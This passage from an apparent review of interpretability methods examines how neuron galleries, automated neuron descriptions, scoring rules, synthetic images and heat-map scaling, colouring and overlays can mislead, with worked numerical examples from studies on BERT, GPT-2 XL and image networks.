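| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top examples clearly share something, since random sentences seldom produced an agreed pattern. But top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced agreed patterns as often as those for single neurons. Nobody trained the model to give these mixtures a meaning, so a shared pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful part of the model.

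Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. However, the study was small and looked only informally at earlier layers. The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, so the "25 neurons" appear to be 25 galleries, and fewer than 25 neurons can have been examined in all four datasets.

### Why the patterns change

The paper proposes three causes, two of which concern geometry. BERT converts a sentence into 768 numbers, which can be treated as coordinates in a 768-dimensional space. A neuron's activation is one of those coordinates.

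The first cause is that the datasets occupy different regions of the space. A simple linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only its position. The second is that sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction are a group of neighbours with things in common.

The same thing happens in geography. The easternmost towns in Great Britain are in East Anglia, and those in Spain are on Menorca. Someone who saw only the British list might conclude that "east" means flat farmland and a cold sea, while someone who saw only the Spanish list might conclude that it means a Mediterranean island. Both lists are coherent because nearby towns resemble each other, but a reader couldn't learn from either one what longitude measures.

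Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes more common as one moves in a particular direction from any point in the model's representation space. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster with no associated direction. They argue that annotators were mostly naming local concepts.

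They tested this by measuring how similar the top ten sentences were to each other and how similar each one was to its nearest neighbours. If a gallery is just a neighbourhood, the two sets of measurements should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for galleries with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear and in the predicted direction, but both values are close to zero. The result is therefore better evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than for the paper's claim that clustering is their main source.

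Unusual sentences may contribute to the illusion, but removing the most distant 1% of sentences, and then 10%, did not eliminate it. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons. Some apparently separate discoveries about different neurons therefore came from the same few sentences.

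The third cause is that annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 in 40 sets. Even a careful person's label for a unit can depend a good deal on this readiness.

### Labels from different image collections

Methods that label units automatically also depend on the data used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a single network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

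Network Dissection, one of the methods tested, finds the parts of each image where a neuron is most active and compares them with regions that people have given labels such as "horse" or "chair". The neuron gets the label with the highest overlap, measured as the area the regions share divided by the total area they cover.

Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some other labels differed only in harmless ways, such as "plant" and "potted plant". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one collection usually scored below the method's normal cut-off of 0.04 in the other. This suggests that most of the neurons with very different labels were not responding to both concepts, though that is possible in principle.

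The best available label can still be a poor match for a neuron's activity. "Pool table" was chosen with an overlap of only 0.069, and "horse" with 0.171. If a display shows only the word, readers can't tell how weak the match is.

The researchers got similar results when they looked for directions in the network's internal state that represent concepts such as "ceiling" or "rock". For each of 32 concepts, they learned one direction from each collection. These directions separated images with the concept from images without it fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

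The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the two sets of photographs contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. When the researchers explained the network's category "corn field" as a weighted list of objects, "dog" was among the top five with Pascal but absent from the top of the list with ADE20k. The Pascal result probably reflects what is in those images more than how the network recognises corn fields. The researchers advise using images that resemble the network's training data.

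### Does more varied data help?

Using a broad dataset seems like an obvious way to prevent the misleading labels that a narrow one can produce. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their work on language models may avoid the illusion partly because their dataset was broad. They took 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large collection that includes code, books and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. All of the 50 sets they tabulated drew on at least two of The Pile's component datasets, and 37 drew on three to five.

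A theme that holds across code, novels and scientific papers is better evidence than one that holds only on Quora, but a varied dataset can still produce a uniform gallery. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's ten highest-activating examples between pairs of datasets, and the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, merging the two datasets would produce a top ten from just one of them. Similarly, the imaginary dataset contained themes A and B, but its top-20 gallery showed only one. Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one type of text.

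Their other argument is stronger. They studied only neurons whose outgoing weights closely match the model's internal representation of a particular word, such as "only" or "together". When active, such a neuron makes that word a more likely prediction. This evidence about what the neuron does comes from its weights, so it does not depend on which texts anyone selects. It is available only for neurons with such a direct connection to the output.

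The study also shows how preparing examples for display can add a pattern to them. To make the prompts easier to read, Neo and colleagues cut words from the beginning as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. They then asked GPT-4 to explain why certain attention heads (components that move information between words) were active on some of the shortened prompts and not on others. For one type of head, the real explanation was that the text repeated an earlier phrase. GPT-4 sometimes answered instead that the head was active on longer prompts, but the difference in length was often a by-product of the trimming.

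### Sampling below the top

A gallery can also include weaker activations. The main options give quite different pictures of the unit with themes A and B.

| Rule for choosing texts | Gallery | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 of theme A | The texts with the strongest response | The other 98% of texts that activate the unit |
| 20 at random from the active texts | On average 2 of theme A and 18 of theme B | What the unit usually responds to | Theme A altogether in about 12% of galleries |
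| Equal steps of activation: 5 texts from each of 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10 | 10 of theme B, none from the empty 6–8 step, 5 of theme A | How the texts change with strength, and the gap between the themes | That theme A is rare, since it fills a third of the gallery |
| Equal shares of the data: 2 texts from each tenth of the ranking | 2 of theme A and 18 of theme B | The full ranking in correct proportion | Very small groups at the extreme |

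The last two rules give very different results for rare, strong activations. Suppose that five more texts, on a theme C, had activations near 15. With steps of equal width, these texts would be alone in their step and all five would appear. With equal shares, they would be among the hundred or so texts in the top tenth, and a draw of two would include none of them about 90% of the time.

What a random sample shows also depends on which texts it is drawn from. The examples in the table come from the 1,000 texts on which the unit is active. If 20 texts were instead drawn from the whole dataset of 100,000, the unit would be inactive on all of them about 82% of the time. From such a gallery, a viewer could correctly learn that the unit is rarely active, but nothing else about it.

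There is little experimental evidence about which rule for choosing examples helps people most. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found that equal steps between the lowest and highest observed values gave the most informative pictures. However, they were displaying directions that summarise a whole layer of an image network, and they relied on their own judgement of the pictures. The low end was as interesting as the high end. Along one direction, images went from edges that were dark on one side to edges that were dark on the other, with the average activation in the middle, so a gallery of top examples would have shown only half of the range.

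Dey and colleagues took precautions against other sampling biases. They recorded each image's activations at a random position because using the centre would have favoured whatever photographers tend to put there. But for the printed figure, they generated 32 pictures along each direction and showed the six most informative. An interactive version included the complete series, so the selection affected only people who relied on the paper.

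Sampling equally from all levels of activation can reveal patterns that top examples miss. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 words appeared in each fifth. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 possible orders). Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The study that undermined the galleries therefore also found evidence of global directions in the model. These directions concerned common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which few people would look for in ten top examples.

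Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where the chosen examples lie in the distribution of the measured values. A gallery could include a small histogram of all the activations, with the displayed examples marked on it. A viewer of the top-20 gallery would then see that its examples came from a thin slice at the right-hand edge.

### Scoring written descriptions

People cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of units, so researchers have automated the labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. The describing model receives text with the neuron's activation for each word or word fragment, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, course notes).

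To score the explanation, a language model reads it and predicts the neuron's activations on some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect match scores 1 and unrelated predictions score about 0. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covers all 307,200 neurons and reports that more than 1,000 of the explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. According to the announcement, an explanation with such a score accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than explaining the neuron.

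A description's score depends on the texts used to calculate it. In the earlier example, the description "theme A" fits 100% of the unit's top 20 texts but only 10% of all the texts that activate the unit.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a simple example of the opposite error, a description that is too broad. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on only the first three, so the right description is "pet".

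| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second does not distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the overlap, which is the number of pictures that satisfy both conditions divided by the number that satisfy either, identifies the right answer.

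The researchers consider perhaps the most common way to check a label to be showing people the top examples and asking whether the label fits. This is a problem because the procedure measures only the first column. Labeling the pet neuron "animal" would earn a perfect score, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo never appear among the top examples.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the idea into two tests for scoring methods. Both start with a list marking which inputs fit a correct description. The *missing labels test* deletes half of the marks at random, which makes the description too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds marks at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. A method passes if the score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. The researchers applied the tests to units in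 image and language models and to simulated ideal units.

Only five of 18 scoring methods passed. Correlation passed when the researchers calculated it over a uniform sample of inputs, but failed when they used a mixture of top examples and random ones, as Bills and colleagues had done. When the description became too broad, the correlation score fell for 99.9% of real units with uniform sampling, but for only 60% with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones.

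A description that is too broad can score as well as the correct one when both are tested on a mix of a unit's top texts and random texts. Suppose a unit is active only on texts about dogs, which make up one text in 1,000, but is described as responding to "dogs or cats". Cats are equally common but appear in different texts. Over the whole dataset, this description has a correlation of about 0.71 with the unit's activity, while "dogs" has a correlation of 1. In a sample of the 25 top texts and 25 random texts, the top texts are all about dogs, and only about 2.5% of such samples include a random text about cats. In the other 97.5%, the two descriptions get exactly the same score.

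The problem is much smaller for units that are often active. In the simulations, for units active on more than 10% of inputs, every method detected the overly broad description except the one that uses only activating inputs. A mixed sample is therefore most misleading for rarely active units, but researchers also have the best reason to use one for those units. Fifty texts drawn uniformly would miss the dog unit's activity in about 95% of cases. Having a language model judge 100,000 texts for each of 307,200 neurons would take about 31 billion judgements, compared with about 15 million for 50 texts per neuron.

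Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scoring methods on units whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, where each unit stands for one category. They measured how reliably each method ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores close to 0. Correlation scored 0.88 over a uniform sample, the best result, but 0.66 over the mixed sample, about the same as checking only the top examples.

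*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) independently audited the GPT-2 XL explanations. It tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations to which the original method assigned the most confidence had high error rates by this standard. Finding texts that fit a description and checking whether the unit is active on them is a good way to detect these errors, but it cannot replace looking at which texts activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on newly written or generated examples of a concept favour descriptions that are too narrow. For example, if the description is "dog", the generated examples will all be dogs, so the test will not show that the neuron also responds to cats.

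### Features from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work on language models studies learned directions instead of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds a layer's activations using only a few of them at a time. These directions are called features, and researchers hope each will have a single clear meaning.

Training encourages features to be active only rarely, and mixed samples work worst for such units. Oikarinen and colleagues list two well-known studies of these features, by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024), among those that scored descriptions on top and random examples. The two studies correlated the ranks of the activations instead of their values, and this version of the score failed both tests. The features' descriptions may still be correct, but a high score is only weak evidence that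 a description is not too broad.

Later work has tried to base descriptions on more than the strongest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing descriptions that hold for a broader set of the texts that activate a feature. It also reports that features are much easier to interpret than neurons, even after removing the neurons' weaker activations to make the comparison fairer. This is encouraging for sparse autoencoders, but any such ranking has the weaknesses of the scores it is based on.

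### Accurate labels for unimportant units

A unit can have an accurate description and still make little difference to what the model does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests for this by swapping activations between texts. If a neuron carries information about years, giving it the activation it would have for a text about a different year should change the model's output to match that year. In these tests, the neurons with the most confident explanations had little or no such effect.

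Evidence from other networks is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos review studies in which researchers switched off units that responded selectively to one category. In some image networks, these selective units were no more important to accuracy than other units, but in a study of language models, removing them did more damage than removing others. Switching off a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracked whether a review was positive or negative, hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. A gallery of selective units may therefore give a poor idea of how the network works, even when every label is correct.

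### Images made to activate a unit

Synthetic images offer a way to avoid choosing a dataset. A computer starts with random noise and calculates the gradient of the unit's activation $a(x)$, much as a gradient heat map does for an output score. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Repeating this many times produces an image with a very high activation.

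Without added constraints, this procedure tends to produce images that people can't interpret. When Dey and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, the results resembled noise. They got recognisable patterns by building the image from waves of different frequencies and by shifting and distorting it slightly at every step. These techniques are common and legitimate, but they mean that the smooth, swirling appearance of a published synthetic image comes partly from the constraints its maker imposed.

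A single picture may also mix several things that activate the unit. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, illustrate this with a neuron in an image classifier. The ordinary synthetic image was abstract and hard to interpret. The top natural images were easier to understand, but left out spiders, which the neuron also responds to. Their solution is to make a separate image for each category by maximising

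$$(\text{match} + \epsilon)\,(\text{activation} + \gamma \times \text{category score})$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ are constants and "match" measures how well the image fits a written prompt for the category. A separate network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions supplies this measurement. The method can reveal a response that the other displays miss. It also rewards an image for looking like a spider to a different network, so the fact that the result looks like a spider is not by itself evidence about the neuron. The activation values that Ju and colleagues print beside their images are more useful for that purpose.

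A more basic objection is that the input that activates a unit most strongly may look nothing like the inputs that normally activate it. In an example that Leavitt and Morcos take from Huszár (2017), a neuron responds to images of random noise, but optimising an image to activate it most strongly may produce a plain grey square.

Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 50,176 values. Let 0 stand for mid-grey, and draw each value independently from a standard bell curve. The density of this distribution, as *typicality addendum* (2020) gives it for $K$ values, is

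$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-K/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2\right)$$

The density is highest at the grey square, where every $x_i$ is 0. But in a noise image the square of each value averages 1, so the 50,176 squares add up to about 50,176. The length of the image is the square root of that sum, which is close to 224. More than 99% of noise images have a length between 222 and 226, while the grey square has a length of 0.

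Suppose the neuron's activation equals the logarithm of this density. The gradient for each pixel is $-x_i$, so a step size of 0.1 multiplies the pixel by 0.9 at every step. After 50 steps, an image of length 224 has shrunk to a length of about 1 and looks almost uniformly grey. The optimisation has worked correctly, because grey gives the highest activation, but someone could collect noise images for years without finding one that looked like this. A gallery of real inputs would show static, which is a much better clue to what the neuron responds to in practice.

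Synthetic images generated to show what a unit responds to can mislead. Researchers have built circuits into image networks that make these images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks normally behave on natural images. Those networks were deliberately altered, but the same researchers found that ordinary networks also process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. Synthetic images are usually unlike the data a network was trained on, so a label based on one needs checking against natural images, including some that activate the unit only moderately.

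## Scale, colour and resolution in heat maps

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, integrated gradients produces 150,528 attributions, one for each of three colours at every pixel. To display them, software typically combines the colour channels, drops the signs, caps the largest values, rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 and assigns colours. Methods that work on a coarser grid also enlarge the result, and many displays lay the heat map over the photograph. Each of these steps can change which regions seem important to the network's output, even though the network stays the same.

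Researchers do not always report how they normalise their heat maps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that Simonyan and colleagues did not.

### Colour channels and signs

Take four pixels from one map, each with an attribution for red, green and blue.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Signed sum | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.3, +0.1 | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
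| B | +0.4, −0.4, 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | +0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that sums the absolute values. This procedure comes from SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image.

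Adding the signed numbers makes pixel B look irrelevant, because its red and green attributions cancel. With absolute values, it looks almost as important as A. Pixels C and D look identical with absolute values, although C raises the score by 0.4 and D lowers it by 0.4. The signed sums add up to 0.9, the four pixels' combined contribution to the score, while the absolute values add up to 2.5, which does not correspond to any change in the output.

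The sign of a plain gradient can mislead viewers, which is a good reason to drop it. If a network classifies a black letter on white paper, brightening a pixel in the letter lowers the score, so the gradient there is negative, even though the black stroke is the best evidence for the letter. The sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the score, so a viewer who took negative values as evidence against the letter would be wrong. With integrated gradients, the sign shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the score relative to the reference, so dropping it removes useful information.

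An experiment in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) supports treating the methods differently. The researchers trained image networks to output a chosen category whenever a certain pattern was present, so they knew which pixels a good map should highlight. On all three of their image collections, gradient-based methods found the pattern better with absolute values. Absolute values mattered less for methods related to integrated gradients, particularly for darker images. The researchers therefore used absolute values for gradients and kept the signs for integrated gradients. Their test measures how well a map finds the pattern, but not whether a viewer can tell evidence for a category from evidence against it.

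### Capping the largest values

A few pixels often have far larger attributions than the rest. Suppose one pixel has an attribution of 50, the 2,000 pixels of the object have attributions of 1, and all other pixels have attributions of 0.05. If the software divides by the largest value, the object's pixels get a value of 0.02, or about level 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The viewer sees one white dot on black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives this as the reason for clipping.

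The SmoothGrad recipe caps values at the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of the pixels do not exceed. In the example that level is 1, so the object appears at full brightness and the background stays dark. The picture is much more useful, but the pixel with an attribution of 50 now looks the same as pixels with an attribution of 1.

A pixel with an extreme value could be a quirk of the gradient or the most important pixel on the map. Sturmfels and colleagues' digit network, for example, relied on the brightness of the top left corner. Clipping the top 1% of values in a map of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph affects about 502 pixels, so a single decisive pixel would have the same colour as about 501 others.

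The cap is also set separately for each image, so about 502 pixels reach full strength in any map, even if every attribution in it is tiny. Bright spots on a clipped map are therefore not evidence that anything in the image had a strong effect.

Cut-offs at the low end of the range remove weak attributions, which can make a network look more selective than it is. Singla and colleagues propose a method that adjusts a penalty until many pixels in the map are exactly zero. In their examples, they looked for settings that blanked at least 75% of the image. The resulting maps are less noisy, as they say, but the black background doesn't mean that the network ignored that part of the photograph.

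### Scaling each image separately

After capping, most software stretches the values to fill the range from 0 to 1. The common formula, *min-max normalisation*, is

$$v' = \frac{v - \min}{\max - \min}$$

where the minimum and maximum usually come from the same image. Suppose that three regions of one photograph have attributions of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.09, and three regions of another have 0.009, 0.0045 and 0.0009. The formula turns both sets into 1, 0.44 and 0, so the two heat maps are identical even though the attributions in the first are a hundred times larger. The weakest region of the first photograph appears black, but its attribution is ten times that of the brightest region in the second.

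*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes what happens when a map of where a network detects a feature is scaled to its own range. In a photograph full of bananas, this scaling can understate the bananas, while in a photograph without bananas it amplifies any faint response, so the two maps can look alike. The paper proposes setting the scale from the attributions in a large set of natural images, so that a map can show a feature everywhere in an image or nowhere.

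*Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses a similar approach for concept maps. It takes the limits for each concept from examples that contain the concept and random examples that do not. In tests of several versions on images with artificial tags, one version gave the best or nearly the best match to the ideal map (high inside the tag and low outside) for two of the tags.

A shared scale, however, can hide differences within a map. If it runs from 0 to 0.90, the second photograph's values of 0.009, 0.0045 and 0.0009 become brightness levels of about 3, 1 and 0 out of 255. The whole map looks black, so the viewer can't see that one region had ten times the attribution of another.

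The right scale depends on what is being compared. Per-image scaling works for comparing parts of one photograph, such as to find which part contributed most to the score. Comparing different photographs requires a shared scale, such as when checking whether a network responds more strongly to a hospital's logo in one X-ray than in another. Readers are likely to compare maps shown side by side in this way, so separate scales can mislead them even when each map is fine alone.

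A shared scale can also mislead when the maps come from different networks. Doubling every score a network produces doubles the attributions for those scores but does not change which category the network chooses. On a shared scale, the network with doubled scores would seem to respond twice as strongly as the original.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes its map at an inner layer of an image network. Such a layer divides the image into a coarse grid and has many *channels*, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each cell. Let $F_{ijk}$ be the activation of channel $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$ of an $H \times W$ grid, and let $S_c$ be the score for category $c$. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which *INSIGHT* (2025), a system for locating signs of manipulation in images, writes in this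 form:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial F_{ijk}}$$

This is the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel. The method then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$M_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F_{ijk}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the category is "cat" and the layer has only two channels, one for fur with a weight of 0.5 and one for wheels with a weight of −0.3.

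| Cell | Fur | Wheels | Weighted total | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's back | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cat's tail | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy car | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |

The wall has no bearing on the score and the toy car counts against "cat", but both appear black. Using absolute values would also mislead, because the car would appear brighter than the tail. Grad-CAM maps are usually meant to show what supports a category, so removing negative values is reasonable. However, the map cannot explain why the network was unsure, because it omits evidence against the category.

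Removing negative values may matter little for finding the most important region. Yang and colleagues kept the negative values in their tests and found that taking absolute values made almost no difference to how well Grad-CAM located the hidden pattern.

The averaging in the first formula also loses information. If a channel raises the score in the left half of the image and lowers it equally in the right half, its average gradient is zero. The channel then disappears from the map, although it affected the score in both halves.

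### Enlarging a small grid

*F-CAM* (2021) reports that common networks shrink the image by a factor of up to 32 before the layer that produces such maps. At that factor, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields a 7-by-7 grid, and each number in the grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Some networks provide a 14-by-14 grid, in which each number covers 256 pixels.

The software usually smooths the squares by *bilinear interpolation*, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with a gradual transition. This hides how coarse the map is, which a viewer would see at once if the squares were drawn as they are. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 1.0 and 0.2, with their centres 32 pixels apart. A pixel a quarter of the way from the first centre to the second gets 0.8, and one halfway gets 0.6, although the network produced neither number. Interpolation gives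 Grad-CAM pictures their typical soft, rounded glow, so the smoothness is not evidence of how the network divides up the image.

Low resolution affects small objects most. *FeatUp* (2024) notes that these maps cannot resolve small objects because the maps come from low-resolution layers. A bird 20 pixels wide fits inside a single cell of a 7-by-7 grid, so a highlight over the bird could equally come from the branch it is sitting on.

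*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) raises the more basic objection that bilinear interpolation does not reflect how grid cells relate to pixels. Each layer of an image network combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so a cell in a late layer can depend on pixels far outside its own square. The paper instead gives each pixel a weighted mixture of values from the whole grid.

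Other researchers try to recover the missing detail. *F-CAM* trains an extra component to enlarge the map, because plain interpolation ignores the colour and texture of objects and gives them inaccurate boundaries. It reports a significant improvement in locating objects. But a sharper outline is not necessarily more faithful, since the extra component can learn where objects end even if the original network did not use their edges. *FeatUp* enlarges the inner layer's activations before computing the map. It tests the map against the network itself by covering the highlighted region and measuring how much the output changes.

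### How scaling affects localisation scores

Researchers often use these maps to locate objects with networks trained only on category names, not on positions. They keep the part of the map above a threshold, draw a box around it and compare this with a box drawn by a person. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of scaling considerably affects the results.

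They used class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and kept negative values until the scaling step. The table shows how scaling affects a map whose values mostly lie between −0.1 and 0.4, with and without a single cell at −0.6.

| Original value | Min-max, lowest cell −0.1 | Min-max, lowest cell −0.6 | Divided by the maximum, either map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
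| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.45, the first map keeps only cells above 0.125. The second map keeps every cell except the extra one, because that cell brightens all the others. Kim and colleagues saw this in real maps, where a small dark hole brightened the background and the box grew to hold the whole photograph. Dividing by the maximum avoids the problem because zero stays at zero.

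Their own method subtracts a low percentile instead of the minimum, so a single extreme cell affects it less. They compared four kinds of scaling on photographs of birds. The scores below are averages over three network designs, and higher is better.

| Training method | Min-max | Divided by the maximum | Min-max with the top capped | Kim and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
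| Hide-and-Seek, which erases random patches during training | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| ACoL, which uses two competing branches | 59.99 | 59.68 | 59.90 | 61.78 |

Hide-and-Seek appears slightly worse than standard training with min-max scaling, but more than three points better with Kim and colleagues' scaling. The choice of scaling could therefore reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether the training method helps. The scoring procedure looks for the best threshold in each case, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the difference. But the procedure applies that threshold to all images, so a scaling method that treats images inconsistently loses points.

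No single scaling method was best in every test. On another dataset, OpenImages, dividing by the maximum beat the new method for both standard training and Hide-and-Seek. The paper claims that the new method improves on min-max scaling in every case, but its results include a few small losses for particular networks. All these scores measure how well a heat map matches an object's position, so they show that scaling matters but not which method gives the most faithful heat maps.

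Researchers can also tune these steps to score well on a test. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), for example, chose its thresholds because they gave the highest scores in nearly all cases.

### Colours and overlays

Signed attributions need a colour scale with two directions, such as blue through white to red, with white at zero. If a map's values run from −0.1 to 0.4 and the software stretches the scale between those limits, white falls at 0.15. An attribution of 0.1 then appears pale blue, as if it were evidence against the category. Running the scale from −0.4 to 0.4 puts white at zero, but the map then uses only a quarter of the blue side.

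The colour scale can also create edges. The interpolated values fall steadily between the two cells with values of 1.0 and 0.2, but if the scale switches abruptly from yellow to red at 0.5, a boundary appears 20 pixels from the first cell's centre. A viewer could mistake this boundary for the outline of something the network had detected. Raising the second cell's value to 0.4 moves the boundary about 7 pixels outwards.

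*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested three colour scales with 455 online participants: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a blue-to-yellow scale designed for colour-blind people. Each participant saw 16 images with heat maps and judged whether the network's prediction was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but their average confidence was 73%.

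The paper reports that the colour scale made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants did barely better than chance with any scale, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The printed tests also compare participants with and without a visual impairment within each scale, rather than comparing one scale with another.

Those comparisons did find that the 78 participants with an impairment, most of them colour-blind, reported less confidence and more effort. The gap was wider with Cividis than with blue-white-red, which would be surprising for a scale meant to help them. One possible reason is that Cividis gets steadily lighter from one end to the other, so viewers can't easily see the midpoint, where positive attributions end and negative ones begin. But the evidence is weak, because the reported significance levels fit the stated group sizes only for blue-white-red, and the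 figures for the other two scales appear to come from far fewer people.

Laying a half-transparent heat map over a photograph mixes their brightness values. If both are grey-scale and mixed equally, a weak attribution of 0.2 over a white wall gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the strongest possible attribution, 1.0, over a black coat gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The wall looks brighter than the coat, although its attribution is a fifth as large. A coloured heat map reduces the confusion but does not remove it when the photograph is also colourful.

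An overlay also makes a coarse map look sharper, because the photograph's detail shows through it. Singla and colleagues object to multiplying attributions by pixel values because this can likewise make a map look sharper, by adding visual features that the attributions do not have. Placing the photograph next to the map avoids both effects, but viewers then have to match the positions themselves.

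### What people accept as a match

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied how display style affects whether people think a saliency map matches an object. They made Grad-CAM maps for photographs and drew them in three ways. A *mask* shows only the parts of the photograph with attribution above a cut-off, a *contour* display draws up to five lines of equal attribution, and a *heat map* gives every value its own colour.

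The 90 participants were university students and people recruited online, with 30 assigned to each style. Each completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw one map drawn with nine display ranges, such as nine cut-offs for a mask, and selected the versions, if any, that captured the object well. The number selected, from 0 to 9, measured how readily they accepted the map.

The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps, with equal numbers of three types. Some covered most of the object but spilled far beyond it, some stayed mostly inside the object but missed most of it, and the rest partly overlapped it. They measured overlap as Network Dissection does, by dividing the shared area by the total area covered by the map and the object together.

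People accepted more versions as the overlap increased, but the rate depended on the style.

| Style | Additional versions accepted per unit of overlap | For an increase of 0.1 in overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 4.36 | 0.4 |
| Contours | 8.53 | 0.9 |
| Heat map | 7.96 | 0.8 |

The last column is easier to interpret because the selection rules limited overlap to about 0.48, well short of a full unit. The difference between contours and heat maps was not significant, and neither was the effect of style on its own. Style mattered only in combination with overlap, so the styles gave similar results for poor matches and differed more as the match improved.

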